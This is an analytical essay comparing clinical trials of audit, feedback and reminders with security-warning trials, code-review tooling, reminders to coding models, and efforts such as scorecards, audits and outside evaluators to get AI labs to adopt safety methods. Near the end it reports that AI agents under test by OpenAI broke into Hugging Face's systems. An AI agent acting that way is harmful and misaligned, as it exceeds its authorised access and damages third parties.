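The visits about antidepressants nearly paid for themselves. They would have done so if adherence had risen by 5.7 points instead of 5.2, or if the effect had lasted 13 months instead of the 12 that Mason and colleagues assumed. The confidence interval runs from a saving of $26 per patient to a loss of $176. In practices with only one or two doctors, adherence rose by 13.5 points, which would turn the loss into a saving of about $5 per patient, though this estimate is also very uncertain.

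The calculation leaves out the doctors' time and the cost of writing the guidelines. It also uses the average gain across all the guidelines, because the trial was too small to estimate a separate gain for each. The conclusion about ACE inhibitors would still hold if these assumptions were quite inaccurate, since the visits account for only about a sixth of the total cost per year of life.

Mason and colleagues conclude that persuading doctors is more likely to be worthwhile for treatments that prevent death or serious illness than for switches to cheaper drugs, where persuasion can easily cost more than the switch saves.

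### A letter to 3,227 doctors

A strategy that costs almost nothing per doctor can pay for itself with a much smaller effect. Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, tested simple feedback letters in 1,581 English general practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top 20% for their area. The researchers randomly assigned 791 practices to receive the letters and 790 to receive nothing.

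In September 2014, England's chief medical officer wrote to all 3,227 doctors in the first group. She told them that their practice prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80% of practices in the area. She suggested that they advise patients on looking after themselves, offer a prescription to use only if the illness did not improve, and discuss the issue with colleagues. Each doctor also received a leaflet to use with patients.

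Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients in the letter group and 131.3 in the control group, a relative reduction of 3.3% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 4.3%). The researchers estimate that the letters prevented 73,406 prescriptions, or about 23 per doctor. Printing and postage cost £4,335, or 6p per prescription avoided, and the health service saved an estimated £92,356 on drugs. At that rate, a reduction of about 0.15% would have saved enough on drugs to cover printing and postage.

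These figures leave out the staff time to prepare the letters and any extra visits by patients who did not get an antibiotic. They also leave out any slowing of the spread of antibiotic resistance, which was the main purpose of the letters. The researchers did not measure patients' health, so they can't rule out that some patients went without a drug they needed. The reduction was mostly in the antibiotics that doctors usually prescribe for coughs, colds and sore throats, which is mildly reassuring.

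A second part of the trial tested posters and leaflets for patients, also against no materials. The posters and leaflets did not reduce prescribing, so a cheap strategy that reaches many people can still waste money.

### Wide reach or personal contact?

The letters cost about £5.50 per practice, while the pharmacists' visits cost about £400. The figures come from different years and the first excludes staff time, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap. The letters were also much cheaper per changed decision. However, putting a heart failure patient on a drug that adds months of life is worth far more than avoiding one antibiotic prescription, so the visits may still be better value.

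More recent programmes vary just as much in price. *Economic evaluation in healthcare implementation* (Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson and Nilsen, 2026), a review of 22 economic studies, describes a peer-coaching programme that cost $374,863 at seven American hospitals, or about $54,000 each. Brief training on children's dental health, combined with changes to the record system, cost between $580 and $1,482 per practice in its first year. Neither study related the cost to the results. Sixteen of the 22 studies reported only costs, so services often know what a strategy costs but not whether it is good value.

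Reach matters most when much of the cost is fixed. The *MyPractice* programme in Ontario sends doctors feedback on their prescribing in nursing homes. According to *Audit feedback interventions to address high-risk prescriptions in long-term care homes*, three rounds of reports cost C$223,691, and 74% of that went on development. The estimated return was C$1.02 per dollar spent (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.93), so the programme may have roughly broken even. Another round would cost about C$19,000 if the costs of sending reports stayed the same. The estimate of savings is weak, though, because it compares doctors who signed up for the reports and read them with doctors who did not sign up.

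The success of one letter does not guarantee that a letter with a different target will work. English officials kept writing to the highest prescribers every winter, and an evaluation of the 2016–17 letter found a reduction of 3.69%. But *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* (Gold, Sallis and colleagues, 2022) tested a letter about broad-spectrum antibiotics in 688 practices and found no effect on the share of prescriptions that were for these drugs. An earlier trial by the same team, *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* (2021), found that a letter to practices whose prescribing was rising did not reduce prescribing either.

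More personal data might help. In an Australian trial that Gold and colleagues cite, a letter comparing doctors' own prescribing with their peers' reduced prescribing by 12.3%. English letters can give only the whole practice's figure, and doctors often assume that their colleagues are responsible for it. This fits the finding that feedback works better with individual data, but the Australian letters were also the first of their kind there, so individual data may not be the only reason for any difference between the two countries' results.

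### Potentially important or disappointing?

Ivers and colleagues note that three Cochrane reviews over ten years found "small but potentially important improvements" from audit and feedback. Sarkar and Samal, by contrast, find decision support disappointing, and most of the gap in care does remain when it is used.

Both judgements can be right, because a strategy can be worth its cost and still leave most of the problem unsolved. Hallsworth and colleagues estimate that sending a letter to every practice in the top 20% for antibiotic prescribing would cut national prescribing by 0.85%, about a fifth of the government's initial target of 4%. They recommend using feedback alongside more intensive strategies because its effect is too small to solve the problem. The letters are still worth sending because they cost so little.

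The disagreement matters more in practice when strategies compete for money or attention. A service that can afford only one programme needs to know which has the highest net value, not just which have a positive one. Prompts also compete for doctors' attention, even when the software costs almost nothing. Kwan and colleagues therefore consider even a small increase worthwhile for vaccinations and well-supported cancer screening, but doubt that a similar gain justifies another alert where the benefit to patients is only presumed.

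## What happens when software engineers are reminded or given feedback?

In several randomised trials, security researchers warned people who run servers and websites about a flaw in their systems. The warnings raised the share who fixed the flaw by between 0 and about 15 percentage points, and in most trials, most recipients did nothing. At Facebook, programmers ignored a list of errors but fixed over 70% of the errors shown to them while colleagues were reviewing their code, although that comparison was not randomised. There is much less evidence on recommendations from bots and colleagues. AI models now write much of the code at some companies, so a reminder may go to a model instead of a person.

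### Warnings after Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. It let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and secret encryption keys. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014. Less than 22 hours later, the first attempt to exploit it reached a network that researchers were monitoring. Fixing it usually took a software update, but a scan on 24 April still found more than 580,000 vulnerable machines.

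After that scan, the researchers looked up 4,648 contact addresses for the machines' networks and randomly divided the addresses into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines, explained the flaw and linked to a recovery guide.

| Time after the first emails | Contacts who had begun patching, warned group | Contacts who had begun patching, group not yet warned | Difference in points |
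|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% | 9.8 |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 |

The gain after eight days is several times the median of 2.7 points for audit and feedback in medicine. But the measure was generous, because a contact counted as having patched if it fixed even one machine on its list. The task was also much simpler than most changes in clinical practice.

These warnings resemble audit and feedback more than reminders, since the researchers measured the recipients' own systems and reported the result. Seventeen of the operators who had replied positively also answered a short survey. All of them already knew about Heartbleed and had begun dealing with it, but their own scans had missed some machines, or they did not control the machines directly. The email gave those with incomplete scans a list of the machines they had missed, much as clinical feedback can list the patients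 who need attention.

The trial can't show whether the warnings increased patching overall or only sped it up, because the second group got its emails after nine days and patching in both groups then levelled off at about 57%. Earlier patching matters a lot here because attackers quickly started looking for vulnerable machines.

After patching a machine, operators also needed to replace its secret key and the certificate issued for it, because an attacker might already have copied the key. A trial that counts only patches would record a machine as a success even if its operator skipped this step. Among popular websites known to have been vulnerable, only 10% replaced their certificates in the month after the flaw became public, and 14% of those kept the old key.

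### Which flaws do people fix?

Heartbleed was famous and urgent, so later trials tested warnings about more ordinary problems. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested three of them:

- Some industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as factories, were open to anyone on the internet.
- Some firewalls blocked traffic that used the older system of internet addresses but let in the same traffic under the newer system.
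- Some servers were set up in a way that let attackers use them to flood a victim with traffic.

The most effective version of the warning tripled the share of contacts who fixed an exposed control system within two weeks, and multiplied the share who fixed a firewall by 2.4. Both shares were very low to begin with, so even after a warning at most 18% of contacts fixed anything, around 11 percentage points more than without one. Many of those fixed only some of their machines. Only the comparison for control systems was randomised. For firewalls, the researchers had to warn everyone before another team published the problem, so they compared the contacts' behaviour with the 25 days before the warnings.

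The warnings had no significant effect on the third problem. Other groups had already sent warnings about such servers, and attackers were already using the ones in the trial, so the remaining operators had probably ignored the problem before. A health service may face the same difficulty if it sends more feedback to doctors who did not respond to the last three rounds.

Two more randomised trials, by a team at Saarland University in Germany, show how much the effect of a warning depends on the flaw. The first covered 44,790 websites. For four fifths of them, the team warned site owners, hosting companies or other intermediaries, and the rest served as a control group. Most of the sites had a known flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites. The others had a flaw in their scripts that could let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. In the second trial, described in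 *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent warnings about newer WordPress flaws and about Git repositories, folders of source code that owners had left open to the public by mistake.

| Flaw | Fixed after a warning | Fixed in the control group | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress, first trial | 25.1% to 26.5% | 23.3% | About 2 to 3 |
| Scripts, first trial | 8.6% to 16.8% | 2.2% | About 6 to 15 |
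| WordPress, second trial | 15.8% to 17.7% | 14.2% | About 2 to 4 |
| Exposed repositories, second trial | 20.4% to 25.8% | 13.0% | About 7 to 13 |

The ranges cover groups that received different versions of the warning. Owners fixed a similar share of WordPress sites and exposed repositories after a warning, but the warning made much more difference for the repositories. WordPress can update itself, and many owners install new versions without thinking about a particular flaw, so many control sites became safe without a warning. Most owners of sites with faulty scripts did not know about the problem, and no automatic update existed to fix it.

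The sites that still had an old WordPress flaw may also have been the neglected ones. Stock and colleagues found that, among owners who read the full report on a WordPress flaw, those who fixed it had last changed their site's content an average of 60 days before, compared with 115 days for those who did not.

Some details of the first trial make its estimates less precise than they look. Nine of the sites with faulty scripts used the same component from an outside supplier. When the supplier repaired it, all nine counted as fixed, and by chance none of them was in the control group, which made the warnings look more effective. There was also some contamination between the groups, which would make the warnings look less effective. At least one administrator warned about one site fixed several others at the same time, and some people owned sites in both the warned and control groups. The two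 trials that allocated contact addresses instead of individual sites were less prone to contamination.

### Wording, channel and repetition

Li and colleagues got the best results by emailing detailed warnings directly to the network's published contact address. They also sent warnings through computer emergency response teams, national bodies that coordinate responses to security problems. Two days after the firewall warnings, 9.8% of the contacts who got the detailed email had fixed something, compared with 3.1% where the researchers wrote to the national team and 1.4% where they asked the American team to pass the information on. One national team reported receiving nothing from the American team, so many of the warnings sent through the American team probably never reached an operator.

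Other trials do not support a firm rule about which channel works best. For WordPress sites in the first Saarland trial, emails to the registered owner did best, with a relative increase of 13.8% in fixed sites over the control group, and emails to general addresses such as "info" did worst, with 7.7%. These corrected figures come from Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Errata Slip*. For sites with faulty scripts, intermediaries such as the emergency response teams did best, but each group had only 185 of these sites, so the ranking could be due to chance.

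Wording seemed to make little difference. In the trial by Li and colleagues, detailed emails were about 55% more effective than short ones after two days, but the gap narrowed later and was not statistically significant. Translating the firewall warning into German or Dutch seemed to make it slightly less effective, perhaps because recipients were suspicious of a translated email from an American university. In the repository trial, owners received the same plain text with or without a digital signature proving who had sent it. They fixed 22.5% of sites after the signed version and 25.8% after the unsigned one. No version in that trial did significantly better than all the others.

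The sender's reputation may not matter much either. Researchers in the Netherlands sent reports about hacked websites under the name of an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation, and found no significant difference in how many owners cleaned up. Clinical feedback seems to work better when it comes from a respected colleague, but none of these senders, including the well-known organisation, worked with the websites' owners.

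Repeating the warning helped little. Li and colleagues waited a month, then sent a second email to a randomly chosen half of the contacts who had fixed nothing. It made no visible difference, but each group had at most about 200 contacts, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. In the repository trial, everyone who had been warned also got reminders after two and four weeks. The gap between the warned and control groups grew from 7 to 11 points after the first reminder and did not grow after the second. The first reminder probably helped, but the trial had no group that was warned and not reminded, so some of the growth may have been a delayed response to the original email.

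### Where the warnings get lost

One version of the email in the second Saarland trial contained an image that loaded from the researchers' server when someone opened the email, so the researchers could follow its recipients from one step to the next.

| Step | Exposed repositories | WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the group | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Someone opened the email | 490 | 642 |
| Someone then read the full report | 129 | 96 |
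| The owner then fixed the flaw | 96 | 32 |

Recipients opened about a third of the repository emails, close to the 34% average uptake of clinical decision support. The true share may be higher, because some email programs block the images used to track opens. Someone went on to read the full report at only a quarter of the sites where the email was opened, but the flaw was fixed at three quarters of those sites. These readers were presumably the most concerned or capable, so getting everyone else to read the report would not produce the same rate. Some owners did not need the report, since 24% of repositories became safe where someone opened only the email, compared with 13% in the control group.

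Spam filters stop some warnings before anyone sees them. The image loaded for 10% of sites whose email went through Google and 37% of those using most other providers, a difference Stock and colleagues attribute mainly to Google's filter. They also tried letters, phone calls, social media and website contact forms, none of which looked more promising than email. But they used these methods only on owners who had already ignored the emails, so the result is weak evidence of how well a phone call would work as a first contact.

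The researchers sent 360 enquiries to WordPress owners who had read the report but left the flaw in place, asking why, and 15 replied. Six thought a fix was unnecessary, for example because they planned to stop using WordPress. Others were not responsible for the site's content or feared that an update would break another part of the site. One had forgotten. So few replies can't show how common each reason is, but they suggest that a better-written email would not have persuaded everyone.

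Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, list similar obstacles found in earlier research: difficulty reaching the right person, mistrust, and recipients who do not think the problem is important. Reaching people is also getting harder. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that the number of flaws and the number of affected parties have both grown, while researchers still lack a reliable way to find contact details on that scale.

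Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, examined a more forceful alternative, quarantining a vulnerable machine until its owner has fixed it. An owner is less likely to overlook a lost connection than an email. Quarantine carries a risk similar to that of a hard stop in prescribing software, because someone may need the blocked service before the repair is finished.

### Feedback during code review

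The recipients in these trials mostly ran software that other people had written. Evidence about people who write software comes from Facebook, where a team developed Infer, a static analyser, which looks for errors in code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened when the team changed how it delivered Infer's results.

At first, Infer checked the whole of Facebook's Android app once a night and produced a list of possible errors. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 of them and assigned them to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them, but almost none were fixed. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, so poor accuracy does not explain why so few were fixed.

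The team then moved Infer into code review, when a colleague checks a proposed change before it joins the main program. Infer examined each submitted change, usually within about 15 minutes, and posted any problems as comments next to the human reviewers' comments. Programmers now fixed over 70% of the reported errors.

Facebook's programmers were less surprised than the team. They explained that an error from the nightly list forced them to stop their current work and figure out how other code behaved, which takes time and concentration. During review, they already had the relevant code in mind. A comment on their own change was also more likely to be relevant to them, whereas the person responsible for an old error might have moved to another project or left the company.

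This is a company's account of its own tool, comparing one period with another, and the first rate is based on a few dozen reports at most. Much more than the timing changed between the periods. The nightly list could include errors that had been in the app for years without causing obvious trouble, while the review comments covered only new errors. A new error is easier to fix because the change is still open, and the programmer's colleagues can see the comment. In trials of paper reminders to doctors, those that arrived during the visit did hardly better than the others, which is another reason to doubt that timing alone explains the 70-point difference.

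The 70% is also a response rate, not a gain over a control group like those reported in clinical trials. Human reviewers would have caught some of the errors without Infer, and nobody measured how many. Facebook could have found out by randomly hiding some of Infer's comments and counting the errors that got through review. Still, chance or fading interest can hardly explain a jump from almost nothing to over 70%, and the advice to deliver reports during review is sound.

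Facebook also chose carefully who received uncertain reports. A second tool, Zoncolan, looks for security and privacy flaws. Missing one of these can do serious harm, so the company accepts more false alarms from Zoncolan. During code review, the tool's reports go to an on-call security engineer, who comments on the change if she thinks the problem is real. This means ordinary programmers see fewer false alarms. Hospitals could similarly send doubtful drug warnings to a pharmacist first.

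Google judges its analysis tools by a stricter rule. It counts a report as an "effective false positive" if programmers see it and take no action, even if the code did contain an error. Clinicians ignore most alerts, and by this standard the alerts are at fault. The rule would be risky on its own, because programmers can also ignore serious warnings, but it gives the people who write the checks a reason to remove useless ones.

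### Recommendations from bots and colleagues

Infer commented on work that programmers had just submitted. In *Sorry to Bother You* (2019), Brown and Parnin tested recommendations that nobody had asked for. They built a bot that recommended Error Prone, a tool that catches common mistakes in Java programs, to 52 open-source projects that did not use it. The bot sent each project a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. The change edited a file so that the project would run Error Prone automatically, and accepting it should have taken little effort.

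The bot was ineffective. Brown and Parnin call its approach the "naive telemarketer" design because it sent everyone the same message, without adapting it to the project or to how people normally interact. Making the recommended action easy was evidently not enough, although clinical prompts seemed to work better when doctors could act within the prompt itself. A doctor who clicks a button orders one test for one patient, whereas a maintainer who accepts the pull request commits the project to a tool that will comment on all its future code.

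All 52 projects got the same kind of message, so the study cannot show whether a person would have got better results. Maintainers whose projects use Greenkeeper, a bot that keeps other software components up to date, have complained that its requests overwhelm them and interrupt their work. Doctors make similar complaints about alerts.

Colleagues may have more success than the bot. In related research, 13 pairs of people worked together on data analysis tasks while observers noted each time one of them suggested a tool to the other. Of 142 suggestions, the partner took up 71 and ignored 35, and the other 36 had unclear outcomes. Partners took up suggestions more often when they were receptive, meaning that they wanted what the tool did or already knew something about it. Politeness and persuasiveness did not clearly matter. The success rate is not directly comparable with the bot's, because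 these people were sitting together with a shared problem, and trying a tool for a minute is a much smaller step than adopting one for good.

Many software companies try to use peer influence by appointing security champions, members of ordinary development teams who encourage their colleagues to write safer code and answer their questions. There does not appear to be any controlled study of whether champions make a difference. The median gain of 10.8 points for opinion leaders in medicine is a poor guide to their effect, partly because researchers usually chose those leaders by asking colleagues whom they trusted, whereas a security champion may have volunteered or been picked by a manager. A company with several dozen teams could test the idea by assigning champions to a random half of them and counting the flaws that reach the finished product.

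### When the programmer is a model

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a company that makes coding models is likely to use them more than most. Where a model writes most of the code, a reminder to write secure code may work better in the model's instructions than in an email to staff.

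Models had plenty of room to improve at writing secure, working code, at least until recently. *BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 of them on 392 tasks, made by combining 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Each task was to write the part of an application that runs on the server, and the code had to work and be secure. Even the leading models rarely managed both. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable, so the finding shows what can go wrong but not how often today's models fail.

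Some of the obstacles that weaken reminders to people do not apply to a model. A company can put the same sentence into every request at almost no cost, and no spam filter will remove it. The model will not tire of the reminder or postpone acting on it. But a general reminder still cannot help a model that has not learned how to avoid a particular flaw.

A reminder can also do harm if the model makes code safer by leaving out or breaking something that users need. Any test therefore has to count programs that are both working and secure. In an invented example, a model writes 100 programs with and without a reminder:

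| | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 60 | 50 |
| Working programs that are also secure | 30 | 32 |
| Secure share of working programs | 50% | 64% |

The last row shows a gain of 14 points, but the number of usable programs rose by only 2, and 10 programs that used to work no longer do. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens to the broken programs. If tests catch them and the model tries again, the loss is small, and the company has gone from 30 to 18 programs that work but are insecure, which are the dangerous ones because nothing about them looks wrong.

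Another approach, suggested by Facebook's experience, is to run an analyser on the model's code and return specific errors while the model is still working on the change. The errors identify what to fix, whereas a general reminder leaves the model to find the problem. The company can also refuse to merge code that fails the check, as many companies already do for code that fails its tests. This would be a hard stop for both people and the model, so the company should first measure how often the check is wrong.

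## How much should one expect from efforts to persuade AI labs to adopt safety methods?

Persuasion alone will probably not get AI labs to use a safety method everywhere it is needed. Clinicians are trained professionals who mostly agree with their guidelines, yet the four strategies typically raise their adherence by only 3 to 11 percentage points. Gains of that size are a reasonable first guess for choices that a lab's engineers make repeatedly, but a poor guide to decisions a company makes once, such as whether to let outside evaluators in. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in autumn 2026, about one and two months, respectively, after promising to, although OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than it had promised. No one has yet measured whether this has made either company's work safer.

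### Are labs harder to persuade than clinicians?

AI labs are likely to be harder to persuade than doctors in some ways. A doctor who prescribes a thiazide instead of a more expensive drug is following a guideline based on trials in patients, and the change is easy for her to make. Few AI safety methods have comparable evidence that they prevent harm, so engineers have more room to disagree about them. A method that delays a new model can also cost the company money and let a competitor get ahead.

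In other ways, labs should be easier to change. A health service that wants to change prescribing across a country has to win over thousands of doctors, whereas a few executives can change how everyone in a lab works. Most work at a lab happens on computers, so the lab can build a check into the tools its engineers already use. Some safety methods, such as one that stops a coding model from deleting a customer's files, also improve the product.

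In the trials closest to this case, warnings to people who run websites and servers produced gains of 0 to about 15 points, not far from the clinical range. This is some support for applying the clinical figures to technical staff, but not to executives.

Some people in online debates about AI safety expect labs to be much more willing to adopt safety methods. They argue that lab leaders privately worry about the risks and would adopt a method that worked, especially if it added little to the cost of building a model. They think the hard part is inventing the method. Others reply that outside researchers can rarely show that a method works, because they cannot test it on the most advanced models.

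The clinical evidence gives some reason to doubt those who are optimistic about persuading AI labs. Ontario obstetricians mostly agreed with the advice to perform fewer caesareans, but only a minority reported acting on it. But the head of a lab can change the rules for the whole company, which an obstetrician cannot do for the whole province. Neither side of this debate appears to cite the clinical reviews.

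*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uneven adoption of safety methods could raise the probability of an AI catastrophe ("p doom"). Without strong efforts on policy, cautious labs would adopt safety standards from outside and slow down while reckless labs carried on, making it more likely that a reckless lab would lead. The argument depends on safety methods slowing a lab down enough to change who leads, so it is weak for methods that require almost no time or money.

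### Repeated choices and single decisions

Engineers choose whether to use many safety methods each time they build or change a model. Someone decides whether to run a test, read a sample of the model's transcripts or report strange behaviour. These choices resemble those of clinicians in trials, because many people make them repeatedly and adherence can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A large lab could give feedback to a randomly chosen group of its teams and calculate how many percentage points higher their adherence is than that of the other teams.

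A gain of 5 percentage points is impossible for decisions that each company makes as a whole, such as whether to publish a safety policy or admit an auditor, because there are fewer than ten leading labs. If there are nine, one more lab adopting the policy raises the share by 11 points.

The figure could instead describe a probability. If persuasion raised each of the nine companies' probability of adopting a policy from 40% to 45%, the expected number of adopters would rise from 3.6 to about 4.1. But chance alone would often move the number by one or two companies in either direction, so no trial could detect the effect.

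The companies also influence one another, unlike practices in a well-run cluster trial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to a pledge from Anthropic by promising to admit evaluators. Trying to persuade one lab may therefore lead several others to follow, or achieve nothing if the first lab refuses, and we can't tell which from an average across clinical trials.

### What partial adoption would achieve

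The table uses an invented example to show what the clinical gains would mean for a repeated choice. Engineers at a lab initially carry out a safety check in 40% of the 1,000 cases that call for it. The gains are close to the median for feedback, the mean for on-screen prompts and the median for opinion leaders.

| Gain in points | Cases checked | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 |
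| 3 | 430 | 570 |
| 6 | 460 | 540 |
| 11 | 510 | 490 |

If each check has the same chance of catching a fault, adding 60 checks to the original 400 should catch 15% more faults. That may be well worth a cheap reminder, but even the largest gain leaves almost half of the cases unchecked.

Partial coverage is worth much less if a single missed case can do serious harm. Suppose the lab releases ten models and all ten need the check. If the releases are independent, the chance that all of them get it is the chance for one release multiplied by itself ten times:

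| Chance that each release gets the check | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% |
| 46% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 96% | 66% |
| 99% | 90% |

The same 6-point gain nearly doubles the chance of full coverage for a lab that starts at 90%, but makes almost no difference to that chance at 40%. However, gains tend to be smaller at high baselines. A strategy that lifts adherence from 40% to 46% has an odds ratio of about 1.28. From a baseline of 90%, the same odds ratio lifts adherence to only 92%, which would raise the chance of covering all ten releases from 35% to 43%.

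The calculation changes if one decision governs every release. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the lab adopts a rule requiring the check, everyone obeys the rule, and nobody does the check without it. Then the chance that all ten releases get checked is also 40%, and raising the chance of adoption by 6 points raises it by 6 points too. When every release matters, it is better to work on getting the rule adopted than to remind people at each release.

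### Scoring companies in public

Public scorecards are the nearest thing to audit and feedback that researchers have tried on AI companies and tracked over several years. Researchers rate each company's practices, compare them with its rivals' and publish the results, so the company, its customers and governments can all react.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators of openness. These include whether a company discloses how much computing power it used and whether outsiders tested the model for risks. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers sent companies their scores before publication and considered their responses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

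| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Researchers' search of public material |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original 100 | Reports by the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Revised 100 | Reports by seven companies, researchers' search for six |

Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from the new method, which let companies publish information in reports written for the index. On average, each company released new information on 16.6 indicators. This is the best evidence that scoring changed anything, because the companies wrote the reports at the researchers' request. Some of the new information was easy to provide, however, and several companies gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create their training data.

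The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, so the arrival of low-scoring companies such as xAI cannot explain the whole decline. But the researchers had also changed the indicators, so a company could have lost points without becoming more secretive. For example, they added a group of indicators on monitoring models after release and kept only one of the earlier indicators on a model's impact.

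Missing reports may have contributed too. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues still found some real reversals. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score had risen from 25 in 2023 to 66.

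Five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Clinical feedback that compares doctors with the average has a similar weakness.

### Grades for safety

The AI Safety Index covers safety more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces it by asking a panel of experts to grade companies on things like testing for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers. In the first edition (2024), Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces part of a magazine article.

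The two latest editions are easier to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also appeared in the previous one and the panel was largely the same:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
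| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies that the panel graded both times, one received a higher grade, three the same grade and four a lower one. The grades are judgements based mostly on public information, which the institute cannot verify. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, may have lowered some grades. xAI's grade may also be lower because the company did not answer the institute's survey this time.

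The scorecard seems to have persuaded some companies to share more. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. But answering a survey is a much smaller step than changing how a company builds its models.

But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped a more demanding commitment, which was to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. These are the four companies with the highest grades, so the division between cautious and reckless labs may be less stable than the forum essay assumes.

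### Did the scores cause the changes?

Neither scorecard has a control group of similar, unscored companies, so it is unclear how much scoring contributed to the changes. Without control practices, the estimated effect of the strategies in the Boston and Los Angeles antibiotic trial would have been about three times the real one.

Changes in AI companies' scores could make the scorecards look more or less effective than they are. Meta's transparency score fell 29 points in one period, and its safety grade rose slightly in another. Meta and several other companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which could explain the better grade. Competition may meanwhile have pushed companies towards secrecy, and they might have become even less transparent if nobody had published the scores.

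Researchers could learn more by randomising the practices instead of the companies. They could privately score every company on 100 practices, pick 50 at random, and send the companies their scores on those 50 and publish them. A year later, they could check whether the companies had improved more on those 50 than on the other 50. Some companies might improve on everything, which would hide part of the effect. But a clear gap between the two sets would be hard to explain except as an effect of sending and publishing the scores.

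A company can raise its transparency score just by describing what it already does, so even a demonstrated effect on scores would not prove that safety had improved.

### Defaults and legal duties

Some of the largest gains in medicine came from defaults, such as the automatic orders for hepatitis C tests. A lab could similarly have its release system test every model and block any model without a result. Someone would still have to persuade the people who control that system, but only once, and the engineers would no longer have to remember to run the test.

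Making a safety check the default does little if managers can ignore the result. The Future of Life Institute finds that xAI has no procedure for how a breach of its risk limits should affect its decisions to release models, and it wants OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule its safety advisers. But a block still needs an override, because without one it could delay an urgent security fix, as the hard stop on warfarin orders delayed treatment.

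Laws also apply to companies that nobody has managed to persuade, which matters if only the cautious ones adopt safety methods. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the leading AI developers. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to WSGR Data Advisor, another law firm's site, the auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, and must report whether the company substantially complied.

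The law's main weakness is that auditors will check companies against safety frameworks the companies write themselves. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies meet their own standards. A company could therefore pass more easily by promising less, as four have already begun to do. It would have to publish any important change to its framework within 30 days and justify it, so outsiders could at least see that it was promising less. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

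There is hardly any direct evidence yet on how well legal duties work for AI safety. In the 2025 transparency scores, companies that had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice on general-purpose AI did slightly better than those that had not, but companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The case for expecting more from rules than from persuasion therefore depends mainly on the clinical trials of defaults and hard stops, and on the larger total effect that comes from covering every case.

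### What has come of the promises made in September 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that such evaluators have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

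As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

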